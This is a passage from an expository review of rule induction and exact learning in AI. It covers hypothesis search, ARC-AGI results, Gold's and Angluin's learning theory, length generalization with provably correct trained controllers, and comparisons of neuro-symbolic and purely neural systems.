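The paper's text says that no reasoning model succeeds on the hard problems, but these figures come from its results table. GPT-4o's rules were all valid Prolog, so its difficulty was finding the right conditions. Raising GPT-5-mini's reasoning setting from low to high increased its score on the hard problems from 7% to 38%, and raised the cost of running the whole test from about $4 to $28.

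The checking program tests each rule on the same trains that appear in the prompt. The scores therefore measure whether a rule fits those trains, and some accepted rules may differ from the intended one.

How much this matters depends on how the trains are chosen. At the first level, the model sees only one eastbound and one westbound train. Two random trains would differ in many ways, and any of those differences would give a rule that fits. Helff and colleagues avoid this on the first five levels by making the two kinds of train nearly identical. If the intended rule is "the train has a long car", the trains differ only in the length of a car, so one such pair can be more informative than several random ones. From level 6 on, the generator draws the trains at random.

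### Hypothesis search: where the errors arise

In *hypothesis search*, a language model first states possible rules in ordinary language and then turns them into programs. Parab, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction*, studied this method on 100 functions that transform lists of numbers, for example by removing repeats and sorting the rest from largest to smallest. They used GPT-4o for each step:

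1. Generate 64 hypotheses from up to ten examples.
2. Condense them into 8.
3. Write 8 Python programs for each remaining hypothesis and run them on the examples.
4. Revise failing programs up to three times, using the error messages.
5. Test the best program on one new example.

The method averaged 48.7% on the new examples, compared with 35.9% when GPT-4o wrote a program directly and 52.1% for people. The 64 hypotheses included a correct one in 46.4% of trials, but the condensed list did so in only 34.5%. In about a quarter of the trials that had a correct hypothesis, condensing the list removed it before any program had tested it. When a correct hypothesis remained, the system solved the new example 95.9% of the time.

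Revision mainly fixed programming errors. When the hypothesis itself was wrong, revision produced a program that fitted all the examples in only 4.3% of cases.

Passing the final test was also weak evidence that the program was right. A language model compared each program that solved the new example with the intended rule and classified 45.4% of them as not implementing it, though it could have made mistakes. A single test is too easy for a wrong program to pass. For example, a program that agrees with the intended rule on 70% of inputs passes one random test with probability 0.7 but ten with probability 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03.

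### ARC-AGI: from grids to games

ARC-AGI, a series of tests that François Chollet introduced in 2019, requires a different rule for every task. In the first two versions, each task shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, one before and one after a transformation, and the system must apply the same transformation to a new grid. Only the resulting grid counts, so the system doesn't have to state the rule.

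*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning system in the annual ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 91.25% on the private tasks, up from 24.03% a year earlier, and that four teams passed 85%.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard. Several language-model agents independently write transformation programs and test them on the example pairs, and another agent then inspects and revises their answers. This is close to hypothesis search, but with a much stronger model. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices, so it can't be credited to program search alone.

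A search without a neural network also solves some tasks. Case and Danger present AlexNot in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. It evolves short programs, using hand-written pattern detectors to guide the search. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks, using 30 seconds of processor time per task at a cost of $0.000035. Combined with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025, it reached 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. AlexNot is far less accurate than the best language-model systems of 2026.

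ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games that come without rules or a stated goal. The score compares how many actions a system needs with how many people need on their first attempt. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Schema, software that has a language model write each game's rules as a program. Schema checks the program's predictions against what happened in the game and uses the program to plan the next moves.

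GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games by itself and 95.35% with Schema. Part of the gain may come from a second attempt, since Schema used more reasoning to replay games that scored below 80 and kept the better result. A player can also choose an action to test a suspected rule, an advantage that INDUCTION doesn't offer.

Newer models need less help. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the Hypothesis Frontier experiments, scored 7.78% on the semi-private games in July 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, by September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in a test that let it carry forward its own notes. Astra scored 99% with a different set-up, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter. ARC Prize also found that Astra builds a compact symbolic model of each game, recording facts such as the lengths of moving parts and what each control does.

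Marcus, a long-time advocate of symbolic world models, found this "*extraordinarily* vindicating", but adds in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that nobody knows how robust the ability is. A high score shows that the model's rules were good enough to win efficiently. They could still be wrong about situations that never came up in the game.

Astra's results suggest that the INDUCTION figures may soon be out of date, at least for train-validity. The increase in exact rules is harder to predict, because GPT-5.6 Sol fitted more of the hard tasks than GPT-5.6 Terra, but both were holdout-exact on 32.8%. A newer model can improve by finding simpler rules as well as by fitting more examples. GPT-5.4 fitted about as many of the original problems as GPT-5.2, but it found a formula no more than 25 nodes longer than the intended one for 32.0% of problems, compared with 19.5% for GPT-5.2.

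### Equations from measurements

*Symbolic regression* is the search for an equation that explains numerical data. Suppose the true law is *y* = sin *x*, and every measurement has *x* between 0 and 0.5. The equation *y* = *x* − *x*³/6 differs from the true one by less than 0.0003 over that range. If the measurements are accurate only to 0.01, no verifier could distinguish the two equations using them. At *x* = 3, however, the true value is 0.14 and the other equation gives −1.5.

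When data are noisy, an equation that passes through every point has fitted the measurement errors too, so train-validity is the wrong goal. The usual remedy is to trade accuracy against simplicity. AlexNot does this by looking for the program that best compresses the data, which means keeping both the program and its errors small. A more complicated equation is then better only if it reduces the errors enough to justify its extra length.

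Case and Danger report that AlexNot-ODE, a version for differential equations, rediscovered known equations from physics, the life sciences and business using sparse, noisy data.

A language model may reproduce a famous equation from its training data instead of inferring it from the examples. LLM-SRBench, a benchmark that Parshin Shojaee and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes this harder by rewriting known equations in unfamiliar forms and adding synthetic ones. The best system they tested, which predates the models of 2026, recovered the correct form in 31.5% of cases.

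### When exact recovery is likely

More examples are needed to rule out the wrong rules in a larger language. Suppose each wrong rule misclassifies 10% of objects. The probability that it agrees with the labels on 100 independently chosen objects is 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003. If the language contains 1,000 wrong rules, the expected number that fit all 100 objects is about 0.03, so a rule that fits is very probably right. If it contains a billion wrong rules, the expected number is about 27,000.

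Allowing longer formulas enormously increases the number of possible rules, so preferring short ones helps, but only if the intended rule is short in the chosen language. A few well-chosen templates can make the search far more reliable, as they did for Z3, but the search cannot find the intended rule if the templates exclude it.

The examples must also rule out plausible alternatives. A second version of INDUCTION includes some worlds whose labels the formula must *not* reproduce exactly. The generator deliberately leaves a few rival formulas that fit all the ordinary worlds, then uses the extra worlds to exclude rivals. The five most accurate models solved 78% to 83% of these problems, but even their short formulas matched only 7% to 15% of new ordinary worlds, compared with 87% to 98% in the main version. Each problem had seven or eight ordinary worlds, about as many as in the main version,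 so the number of examples can't explain the difference. Here, neither the verifier nor a preference for short formulas was enough to identify the intended rule.

If more labels are available, the most useful new example is one on which the remaining hypotheses disagree. In the opening example, "even" and "power of 2" give the same answer for 16 but different answers for 6, so only the label for 6 can distinguish them.

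## Whether a network can learn an algorithm exactly

In program search and rule induction, a network writes down a rule and a separate system applies it. A network can also carry out a rule with its own weights. For example, a network trained on sums may output the digits of a new sum directly. There is no formula to check, and it is hard to tell whether the network will be right on every input, including inputs far longer than any in its training data.

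### Low average error and no error

Ordinary training aims for a low average loss over inputs drawn from some distribution. *Exact learning* demands a correct answer on every input, which means that the worst case counts and not the average. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, show how far apart these goals can be. They consider two rules for comparing a left and a right number:

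- Answer "yes" if left ≥ right.
- Answer "yes" if left > right.

The two rules differ only when the two numbers are equal. With random 32-bit numbers, that happens about once in 4.3 billion pairs, so a network that learned the wrong rule would score almost 100% on any random test. György and colleagues prove that with fewer than about 2.1 billion random examples, any learner has at least a one-in-four chance of failing on one of the two rules.

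A standard network trained by gradient descent needs just as many random examples even if the designer wants only the first rule. Swapping the two numbers and exchanging "yes" and "no" turns one rule into the other, and the network has no built-in bias toward either of two rules related in this way.

A teacher who knows the rule could distinguish the two with a single equal pair. György and colleagues also prove that 130 well-chosen examples are enough to teach one standard kind of learner this comparison exactly. The choice of examples can therefore matter far more than their number.

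### Gold's theorem

In 1967, E. Mark Gold studied what a learner could achieve with unlimited examples. The learner receives input-output pairs one at a time, in an order that eventually covers every input, and proposes a program after each pair. It succeeds if it settles on a correct program after finitely many mistakes, even if it cannot determine that it has done so.

Gold proved that no learner can succeed for every computable function. Papazov and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning Algorithms in the Limit*, describe the proof as a diagonalization that forces the learner to keep changing its mind. It can go like this:

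1. Give the learner the output 0 for one input after another. A function that stays at 0 forever is computable, so a successful learner must at some point propose a program that predicts 0 for the next input.
2. Make the next output 1, so that this program is wrong.
3. Go back to 0 until the learner again proposes a program that predicts 0 for the next input, then repeat step 2.

The resulting function is computable because a program can produce it by simulating the learner and running the programs it outputs in parallel, in case one never halts. Yet the learner outputs a wrong program infinitely often.

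The theorem is about the class of all computable functions, so it doesn't rule out learning addition from sums. Papazov and Flammarion prove that a learner can identify every function computable in polynomial time from input-output pairs alone. The learner tries programs in order of size and discards any that give a wrong output or exceed a time limit. Without the limit, it couldn't distinguish a slow program from one that never stops. The method is impractical because the effort grows faster than exponentially with the size of the target program. They also show that all computable functions become learnable if the learner is given the steps of the computation.

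### Learning by asking

Angluin (1987), in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, gave the learner a more active role. It has to identify an unknown set of strings and may ask a teacher two kinds of question:

- **Membership query:** Is this string in the set?
- **Equivalence query:** Does this automaton recognize exactly the right strings? If not, the teacher returns a string on which it is wrong.

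Her algorithm, L\*, is the one that the question router described earlier used to learn its categories. Suppose the set contains every string of *a*s and *b*s with an even number of *a*s:

1. L\* asks about the empty string. The answer is "yes", which gives the first state.
2. It asks about *a* ("no") and *b* ("yes"). So far *b* behaves like the empty string, so reading a *b* leaves the automaton in the first state. The different answer for *a* requires a second state.
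3. It asks about *aa* ("yes") and *ab* ("no"). From the second state, an *a* therefore leads back to the first, and a *b* changes nothing.
4. Every letter now leads from each state to a known state, so L\* submits this two-state automaton, and the teacher confirms it.

That took five membership queries and one equivalence query. If the number of *a*s had to be divisible by 3, L\* would at first wrongly treat *a* and *aa* as the same state, because both get the answer "no". The teacher could then return *aaa*, which belongs to the set. L\* would find that adding an *a* to *aa* gives a member of the set but adding one to *a* does not, and would split the state in two.

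The number of queries L\* needs grows only polynomially with the size of the smallest correct automaton and the length of the counterexamples. Unlike Gold's learner, L\* halts once it has found a correct automaton. In 1988, Angluin defined exact identification to require that the learner halt and make a single guess that is exactly right.

The equivalence query is the hardest requirement to meet. However many strings the learner asks about, infinitely many other automata give the same answers for those strings, and few real tasks come with a teacher who can rule them all out. The router's test questions, for example, could reveal errors but not prove there were none.

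### Whether reliable deduction requires it

György and colleagues argue that AI systems can't reason reliably until researchers make exact learning their goal. A general-purpose system has no fixed distribution of inputs, so its developers must prepare for every distribution, and doing well under every distribution means being right on every input. They say developers usually find a benchmark where the model fails, add training data and then look for the next failure. Their examples come from models that are now old, and they acknowledge that newer models often fix the reported problems, but they are concerned that people keep finding similar ones.

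A verifier weakens the case considerably. György and colleagues concede that when a network only guides a search over symbolic inputs, as in AlphaProof, its mistakes can slow the system down but can't make it return a wrong answer. A code interpreter also helps, because the network only has to write a few correct lines of code for addition once, instead of getting every digit right with its own weights every time it adds.

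They reply that many problems don't arrive in symbolic form, so a learned translator has to convert them without error. They cite a 2025 system that translated 76% of problems correctly when the problems resembled its training data and 46% when they didn't. Those numbers will have improved, but the translator can still make mistakes. A learned verifier has a similar problem, because it is also a network and can accept a wrong answer.

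However, exact learning is hardest to define in these cases. "Correct on every input" has a clear meaning for addition, where anyone can write the program and let an interpreter run it, but a much less clear one for a tax question in ordinary language. György and colleagues recognize that such problems are rarely fully specified but don't think this is fundamental. The argument for exact learning therefore applies only to the parts of a system whose output nothing else checks, and a good design keeps those parts small.

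### How learned algorithms fail

A simple test of exactness is *length generalization*, which means training a network on short inputs and testing it on longer ones. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2026) reports that a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, learned to reverse strings of 40 symbols without error but did no better than chance by length 50. Researchers have improved such results with special input formats, position labels and written intermediate steps. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) reports that these techniques let transformers do arithmetic on inputs about two to seven times the training length, but accuracy falls as the numbers grow.

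The Neural GPU, a 2015 network, seemed to do much better. After training on binary numbers of up to 20 digits, it correctly added random 2,000-digit numbers. A year later, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever found that it failed on sums with long carries and on some highly regular numbers.

Random tests of binary addition hardly ever contain a long carry. An incoming carry passes through a column only if exactly one of the column's two digits is a 1, which happens half the time. Two 1s produce a new carry regardless, and two 0s stop the incoming one. The chance that a particular carry passes through at least 20 columns is therefore about one in a million, and only about one in 2,000 random 2,000-digit sums contains such a carry. But adding 1 to a number whose digits are all 1s sends a carry through every column.

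Failures like these could mean that the network can't represent the algorithm or that training doesn't find it. In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) separated these explanations using *neural compilation*, which calculates a network's weights directly from an algorithm instead of training them. They used graph neural networks, which keep a list of numbers for each node of a graph and update it with information from neighbouring nodes. For Bellman–Ford, a shortest-path algorithm, each node needs only four numbers: its distance from the start, whether the search has reached it, the previous node on the path and its own label. The compiled network has about 500 parameters.

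They compared this with trained networks on three algorithms. Breadth-first search explores all the neighbours of a node before moving further out, while depth-first search follows one path to its end and then backs up. The tests used larger graphs than the training data:

| Algorithm | Average accuracy | Best run | Average when trained without intermediate steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 94.8% | 99.7% | 98.7% |
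| Bellman–Ford | 86.6% | 92.2% | 90.1% |
| Depth-first search | 11.8% | 21.0% | 16.5% |

All three scored about 99% on graphs of the sizes used in training. Saldyt and Kambhampati suspect that gradient descent favours algorithms whose steps can run in parallel, such as breadth-first search. The length of the training examples doesn't explain the gap, because breadth-first search still reached 92.9% when its steps came one at a time.

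Even the accurate networks didn't work like the algorithms they imitated, since their attention patterns matched those algorithms only in the first few steps. Further training could also ruin a compiled network that started out correct, depending on the order of the data.

The evidence is weaker for depth-first search. The paper presents compiled networks only for the other two algorithms, so it doesn't show that this architecture could have performed depth-first search. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) proves that graph networks can learn all three exactly, but the proof applies to infinitely wide networks.

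### What short examples can determine

He and Wu offer an explanation for the failures on long inputs. One way to reverse a string is to store each symbol under its position number. If no training string had more than 40 symbols, position 41 is new, and the training data do not determine what the network will do there.

The other procedure moves a counter up for each symbol it reads and down for each symbol it writes. At each writing step, it looks up what it recorded the last time the counter had the same value. Its decisions depend only on whether it is reading or writing, the current symbol and the symbol it finds, not on the counter's value. There are eight such situations, and all of them occur in strings of one or two symbols, so longer strings need more memory but no new decisions.

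He and Wu built a memory of this kind by hand and trained only the controller that operates it, using strings of at most five symbols. When they then gave the controller a larger memory, it reversed a string of a million symbols without error.

### A small controller on an unbounded grid

Papazov and colleagues also separate a small learned controller from a memory that can grow, in this case an unlimited grid of cells. At each step, the controller reads the symbol in one cell, writes a symbol there, and moves to a neighbouring cell or stops. It learns from the recorded actions of a hand-designed program that works on the same grid.

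For binary addition, the expert does roughly the following:

1. Put a marker below the last digit of the first number.
2. Go to the last digit of the second number, erase it and walk back to the marker.
3. Add the erased digit to the one above the marker. If there is a carry, move left, changing each 1 to 0, until a 0 or a blank cell can become a 1.
4. Move the marker one column to the left and repeat from step 2 until the second number is gone.
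5. Erase the plus sign and the marker, and stop.

A training example, or trace, lists what the expert read, what it wrote and where it moved, but not its internal state. In step 2, the expert has to remember whether it erased a 0 or a 1, but the walk back looks the same in both cases. The controller must therefore learn on its own to remember the erased digit.

The controller's internal state is a list of numbers *h*. For each symbol *x* that it can read, it has three learned matrices:

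- new state = *A*[*x*] · *h*
- scores for what to write = *B*[*x*] · *h*
- scores for where to move = *C*[*x*] · *h*

It takes the action with the highest score. If *h* is all 0s except for a single 1, the position of the 1 identifies a state, and the matrices can work as an ordinary table of instructions. Training starts from a simple fixed setting and uses gradient descent to predict the expert's next action.

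The table shows the selected runs. The tests stopped at the lengths in the last column, so the controllers may work on longer inputs:

| Task | Traces | Longest training input | Parameters | Longest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 25 | 3 digits | 891 | 5,000 digits |
| Decimal addition | 250 | 3 digits | 8,227 | 5,000 digits |
| Binary multiplication | 100 | 5 digits | 5,280 | 1,000 digits |
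| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 162,108 | 1,000 digits |
| Universal simulation | 75 | 5 symbols | 4,335 | 500 symbols |

To pass an arithmetic test, a controller had to match every action of the expert on ten random pairs of numbers and on all pairs made up of one repeated digit, such as 999…9 + 999…9. When each number has 5,000 digits, adding 999…9 + 999…9 takes 50,070,010 actions. A controller that made a random error once in ten million actions would complete this sum correctly less than 1% of the time.

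All nine training runs for binary addition passed the random tests at 5,000 digits, but only five also passed the tests with repeated digits. The other four had the same kind of hidden weakness as the Neural GPU. For decimal multiplication, two of nine runs passed both kinds of test. Two older types of recurrent network also reached the limits on binary addition and multiplication, so the result doesn't depend on the new design.

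In *universal simulation*, the grid contains the instructions and input for a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The controller has to carry out whatever instructions it finds. After training on traces from five Turing machine programs, it also ran five new ones, including programs that reverse or copy a string, without any change to its weights. The longest run took more than 15 million actions.

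The training data didn't guarantee this outcome. Papazov and colleagues constructed a 14-state controller that matches the 11-state expert on every sum of numbers with up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. He and Wu warn that a controller with spare states can learn such a rule by counting steps. Yet in a variant with two or three times as many states as the expert, five of six binary-addition runs still passed the longest tests. Gradient descent seems to favour the general rule here, and nobody has explained why.

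### From a trained network to a proof

Passing a 5,000-digit test doesn't prove that a controller can handle 5,001 digits. Papazov and colleagues show that no method can calculate a sufficient test length for every pair of controllers, because such a method would also solve the halting problem. That problem, determining whether any given program ever stops, is known to be unsolvable.

They therefore extract a small automaton from the network and prove that it is correct. One extraction method works as follows:

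1. Run the trained controller on many inputs and record its internal states.
2. Group states that lie close together, and treat each group as one state of an automaton.
3. If the same group and symbol lead to several groups, merge those groups.
4. If states in one group call for different actions on the same symbol, the groups are too coarse. Halve the distance that counts as close and start again.

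For binary addition, this gave an automaton with 22 states. A second method uses a version of the controller whose matrices contain probabilities. Additional training pushes each probability towards 0 or 1, and the extraction keeps the most probable option in each case. This gave an automaton with 17 states.

Neither automaton has the same number of states as the expert, so the proof can't match their states one to one. Instead, it divides the expert's work into 27 phases, such as "carrying a 1 back to the marker", and lists the automaton states that can occur in each. The 22-state automaton has 50 combinations of phase and state to check. In each one, the expert and the automaton must write the same symbol, make the same move and continue to the same next phase. If they agree at one step, they therefore agree at the next, so by induction they agree on numbers of any length.

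GPT-6 Astra wrote eight proofs of this kind, covering all five tasks. The researchers verified the arguments, and a program checks the finite lists of transitions. The extracted automata are therefore exact hypotheses.

The proofs extend to the networks only under further assumptions. For the first extraction method, the automaton must already include every transition that future runs will use. The evidence for this varies widely between tasks. The automaton for binary addition stopped changing after the first few of 100 runs, but the one for decimal multiplication was still changing near the 1,870th of 2,000 runs.

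The second method works only if the network's internal state stays close enough to a single 1 that the right action always has the highest score. After the additional training, every selected probability was within about 0.00000025 of 1. That limits the error in a single step, but nobody has proved that small errors don't build up over millions of steps.

### How far the result reaches

A trace provides far more information than a problem and its answer. The Neural GPU had to learn a method from about 200,000 problems and answers, whereas the 25 traces show a method being carried out. An earlier system, the recursive Neural Programmer-Interpreter, also learned addition and was proved correct, but its training data marked where each subroutine began and ended. The new controllers don't need those labels, although a person still had to design the expert.

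Detailed steps alone don't guarantee exactness. Saldyt and Kambhampati's networks did no better with them. György and colleagues trained a transformer to write out each step of simple logic problems, and it scored 99.9%, not 100%, on problems from a different generator. Papazov and colleagues' controllers also have the advantage that the grid stores all the intermediate results, so each decision depends only on one symbol and a small internal state.

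Papazov and Flammarion proved that no algorithm can learn every possible grid expert if the number and length of the traces grow only polynomially with the expert's size. Some experts have rules that show up only in very long runs. Short traces were enough for these five tasks, but they may not be enough for a new one.

These controllers have little practical use as calculators, because anyone who has the expert program can run that instead. When nobody knows the algorithm, there are no traces to learn from and no expert to check the result against. The experiments do show that gradient descent can find an exact rule from a few short demonstrations. We can be certain the rule is exact only after turning the network into an explicit automaton, which a user could then run instead of the network.

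## Neuro-symbolic systems against purely neural ones

Most tasks, such as checking a news story or steering a robot arm, have no known exact procedure. For these tasks, whether a symbolic component is worth adding depends largely on how it affects accuracy and cost.

### Seven tasks

Delvecchio and colleagues surveyed neuro-symbolic papers from leading conferences on language and vision, and compared seven methods with purely neural rivals. The last column shows how far the neuro-symbolic method was ahead or behind, in points:

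| Task and benchmark | Neuro-symbolic method | Score | Neural rival | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between things named in a document (DWIE) | JMLR, 2024 | 77.9% | DocRE-CLiP, 2024 | +10.8 |
| Temporal common sense in dialogues (TIMEDIAL) | LECTER, 2023 | 71.5% | GPT-3.5, 2020 | +6.5 (metrics differ) |
| Spotting fake posts from text and image (Weibo) | NSLM, 2024 | 84.4% | SAFE + Hami-m³d, 2024 | −3.7 |
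| Goal-oriented dialogue (MultiWoZ 2.1) | NS-Dial, 2022 | 10.6 BLEU | GALAXY, 2022 | −9.4 |
| Temporal common sense, multiple choice (McTACO) | SLEER, 2022 | 69.0% | ALICE, 2020 | −10.5 |
| Questions about 3D scenes (Sr3D) | NS3D, 2023 | 67.0% | GPS, 2024 | −10.5 |
| Checking claims against evidence (FEVER) | QA-NatVer, 2023 | 70.3% | SFAVEL, 2024 | −20.0 |

(BLEU measures how closely a generated text overlaps with a reference text.)

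The neural system won five of the seven comparisons. LECTER's lead over GPT-3.5 is hard to interpret because LECTER's score depends on its two top-ranked answers, while GPT-3.5's is ordinary accuracy. The neuro-symbolic system therefore clearly won only on document relations. All the systems date from 2020 to 2024, so the table doesn't show how current ones would compare.

Rules suit the document task because a relation often follows from facts in separate sentences. If one sentence states that a woman runs a ministry and another states which country the ministry belongs to, a rule can combine the two facts. But JMLR and the competing system scored about the same on other benchmarks.

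The FEVER gap has a lot to do with training data. QA-NatVer builds a readable proof for each verdict but learned from a small training set, while SFAVEL needed no labels and could learn from far more text. On Weibo, the neural model probably benefited from more advanced vision models. These comparisons therefore don't isolate the effect of the symbolic component.

More labelled data can also reverse the result. Delvecchio and colleagues describe a system that learns the structure of dialogues using a logical loss. It did well with few labels, but a simpler neural version overtook it as the number of labels grew. In the digit-addition experiments described earlier, DeepProbLog's lead over a plain network shrank from 44 percentage points with 300 training pairs to 4 with 30,000.

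### Problems with the comparisons

Many papers use toy tasks designed around their own method instead of shared benchmarks. In reinforcement learning, Delvecchio and colleagues found that each method is tested on its own custom tasks or games. In *Neural-Symbolic Integration with Evolvable Policies* (2026), for example, the system reads eight handwritten digits and gives a yes-or-no answer. The researchers considered a direct comparison with other neuro-symbolic frameworks "not feasible", so their baseline was an ordinary neural network trained on the same labels. That comparison can show whether the symbolic component helps on this task, but not whether the method improves on frameworks such as DeepProbLog or Scallop.

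Even shared benchmarks can mislead, as the inconsistent baselines on WN18RR showed. Figures for money, environmental impact and computing resources are often missing, and Marra and colleagues want researchers to report them alongside accuracy. They describe the idea that explicit knowledge allows smaller models and less training data as a research *hypothesis*.

When papers do report efficiency, the results depend heavily on the systems used for comparison. *Learning neuro-symbolic convergent term rewriting systems* (2025) presents a system for solving symbolic formulas that has far fewer parameters than the language models it was compared with and runs much faster. But the Neural Data Router, a specialised neural network, was slightly smaller and faster still. Most of the efficiency gain over language models therefore seems to come from specialisation, which doesn't require symbols. *REASON*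 (2026) reports that AlphaGeometry is more than twice as efficient as language models that reason step by step, but AlphaGeometry is also specialised.

*Taxonomic Networks* (2025) compares a symbolic and a neural way of learning to classify images. The symbolic learner was faster on handwritten digits (86 seconds against 133) but slower on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs (234 seconds against 169). It also used more memory, about 700 megabytes against 500. However, it ran on a single processor core while the neural learner had a data-centre graphics card, so the running times don't reflect how much less hardware it needed.

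Pretrained models have also weakened the case for training a special perception network. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* compares trained models with prompted ones. On CLEVR and on CLUTRR, a test about family relationships, the smallest pretrained models did worse than networks trained with Scallop, but larger ones matched the trained networks or came close. Both approaches keep the symbolic program, so the result is not an argument against using symbols.

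### Paying once for a reusable procedure

A symbolic procedure can save money when the same task comes up repeatedly. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) studies agents that operate ordinary software. Constructing a reusable policy for a task has an initial cost, but running the policy is much cheaper than having a language model work through the task again. The break-even point is

number of runs = construction cost / (agent's cost per run − policy's cost per run)

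If building a policy costs 10 dollars, an agent run costs 1 dollar and a policy run costs 2 cents, the policy pays for itself after about 10 runs. In the experiments, an agent run cost roughly 15 to 217 times as much as a policy run, and the policy broke even after 3.1 to 26.8 runs.

The policy pays off sooner when the agent is more expensive. Building the policy cost two to three times as much with Claude Opus 5 as with GPT-5.6 Terra, but each agent run cost four to six times as much, so the policy broke even in less than half as many runs. These figures come from only two benchmarks and two models, and the policy doesn't help with a task that someone needs to do only once.

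### Robots and the Towers of Hanoi

The most detailed recent comparison of data, energy and accuracy is in robotics. In *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm play the Towers of Hanoi with blocks. The arm had to move a stack from one platform to another, one block at a time, without putting a larger block on a smaller one.

The neural system was π0, an open model that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. The researchers fine-tuned one version to play the whole game and another to follow step-by-step commands taken from a correct plan. The neuro-symbolic system used demonstrations to learn a formal description of the possible actions. A planner then chose the sequence of actions, and a separately trained neural controller carried out each one.

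| | π0, whole game | π0 with correct plans | Neuro-symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 300 | 300 | 50 |
| Training time | 40 hours | 40 hours | 34 minutes |
| Training energy | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ | 0.85 MJ |
| Single moves completed | 87.0% | 59.6% | 99.0% |
| Three-block games completed | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Four-block games completed | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| Energy per three-block attempt | 7.96 kJ | 6.94 kJ | 0.83 kJ |

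Training π0 took about 80 times as much energy as training the neuro-symbolic system, not counting π0's original pretraining. When running, π0 used about 23 kilojoules for each three-block game it completed, compared with 0.9 kilojoules for the neuro-symbolic system.

The planner may not be the main reason for the gap on three blocks. That game takes seven moves. If each move succeeds independently with probability 0.87, all seven succeed with probability 0.87⁷ ≈ 0.38, close to π0's actual 34%. The same calculation for the neuro-symbolic system gives 0.99⁷ ≈ 0.93, and it completed 95%. Better control of single moves could therefore account for most of the difference. (The moves weren't really independent, since π0 usually finished a game once it had got past the early steps.)

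Duggan and colleagues also attribute π0's failures mainly to imprecise movements, and giving the model correct plans didn't help. The neuro-symbolic system had a separately trained object detector, and its controllers worked with positions relative to the gripper, but a purely neural system could have used both.

The planner's contribution is clearer with four blocks. The neuro-symbolic system was trained only on examples of stacking, not on Hanoi games of any size, yet it completed most of the 15-move games. π0 tended to repeat the three-block solution. Even when instructed to put the first block on the middle platform, it usually moved toward the right-hand one.

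This was one simulated task with strict rules, and people had labelled the transitions between states in the demonstrations. Marcus welcomes the result but points out in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that the system is "purpose-built" and that a general one would have to work out what each new task requires.

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *NS-VLA* by adding a symbolic plan to an existing robot model. Their system divides an instruction into basic steps, tracks the current step and directs the robot model to carry it out. Success rose from 71.2% to 76.5% on the LIBERO benchmark, from 45.4% to 51.8% on a harder version, and from 40% to 60% on a real robot. These gains are much smaller than the gap in the Hanoi experiment, and the plan may not explain all of them, because the new system also learned from its own successful attempts.

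The benefit was large in simulated households. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a vision-language model looks for the few facts that matter for a task, such as where a cup is, and writes them as a planning problem, which a planner solves to find the actions. The system completed 94.5% to 99.5% of tasks in one simulator and 90.3% to 97.8% in another. A small model with the planner was more reliable than a much larger model that had to see, remember and plan by itself. Household tasks suit this method because a short list of facts and actions describes them well.

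### The case for explicit symbols

Belle and Marcus base their argument less on average scores than on guarantees, expert knowledge and reliability outside the training data.

Guarantees are the strongest argument for neuro-symbolic systems because the argument still holds as neural models improve. A long record of good behaviour doesn't prove that a network's next output will be acceptable, but an explicit check can rule out outputs that violate the check's specification. Belle and Marcus add that formal methods may miss harms that nobody can quantify.

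Expert knowledge matters most when the data don't reflect it. For example, doctors avoid prescribing two drugs that are dangerous together, so medical records contain almost no examples of patients taking both. A designer can forbid the combination with a rule or put a warning in a language model's prompt. Both methods depend on the expert being right, and the model may also fail to follow the warning.

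Belle and Marcus base their argument about reliability outside the training data on the nature of logic. A valid inference stays valid when the names in it change. For example, if all wugs are blue and Pim is a wug, then Pim is blue, whatever a wug is. They think language models may do well on familiar tasks but struggle with slight variations, and conclude that a separate solver is "unavoidable".

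That conclusion goes further than the evidence. It relies on a 2022 study of planning and on 2025 studies from Apple and Salesforce, all of which tested models that newer ones have since surpassed. Language models also wrote gold-medal Olympiad proofs in 2025 without a formal engine. An explicit rule is reliable in new conditions only if it still applies there. Addition works everywhere, but "always stop at a red light" is wrong for an ambulance in an emergency.

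Belle and Marcus themselves say neuro-symbolic AI is probably necessary but not sufficient. Others doubt that it is necessary. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is known for the "bitter lesson" that general methods using more computation eventually beat hand-built knowledge. He told Nature that adding a symbolic element is "probably a mistake". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has called neuro-symbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn.

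### Symbols inside the network

An intermediate view is that symbols matter but networks can develop them without a designer's help. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* by replacing a network's internal representations with a formula.

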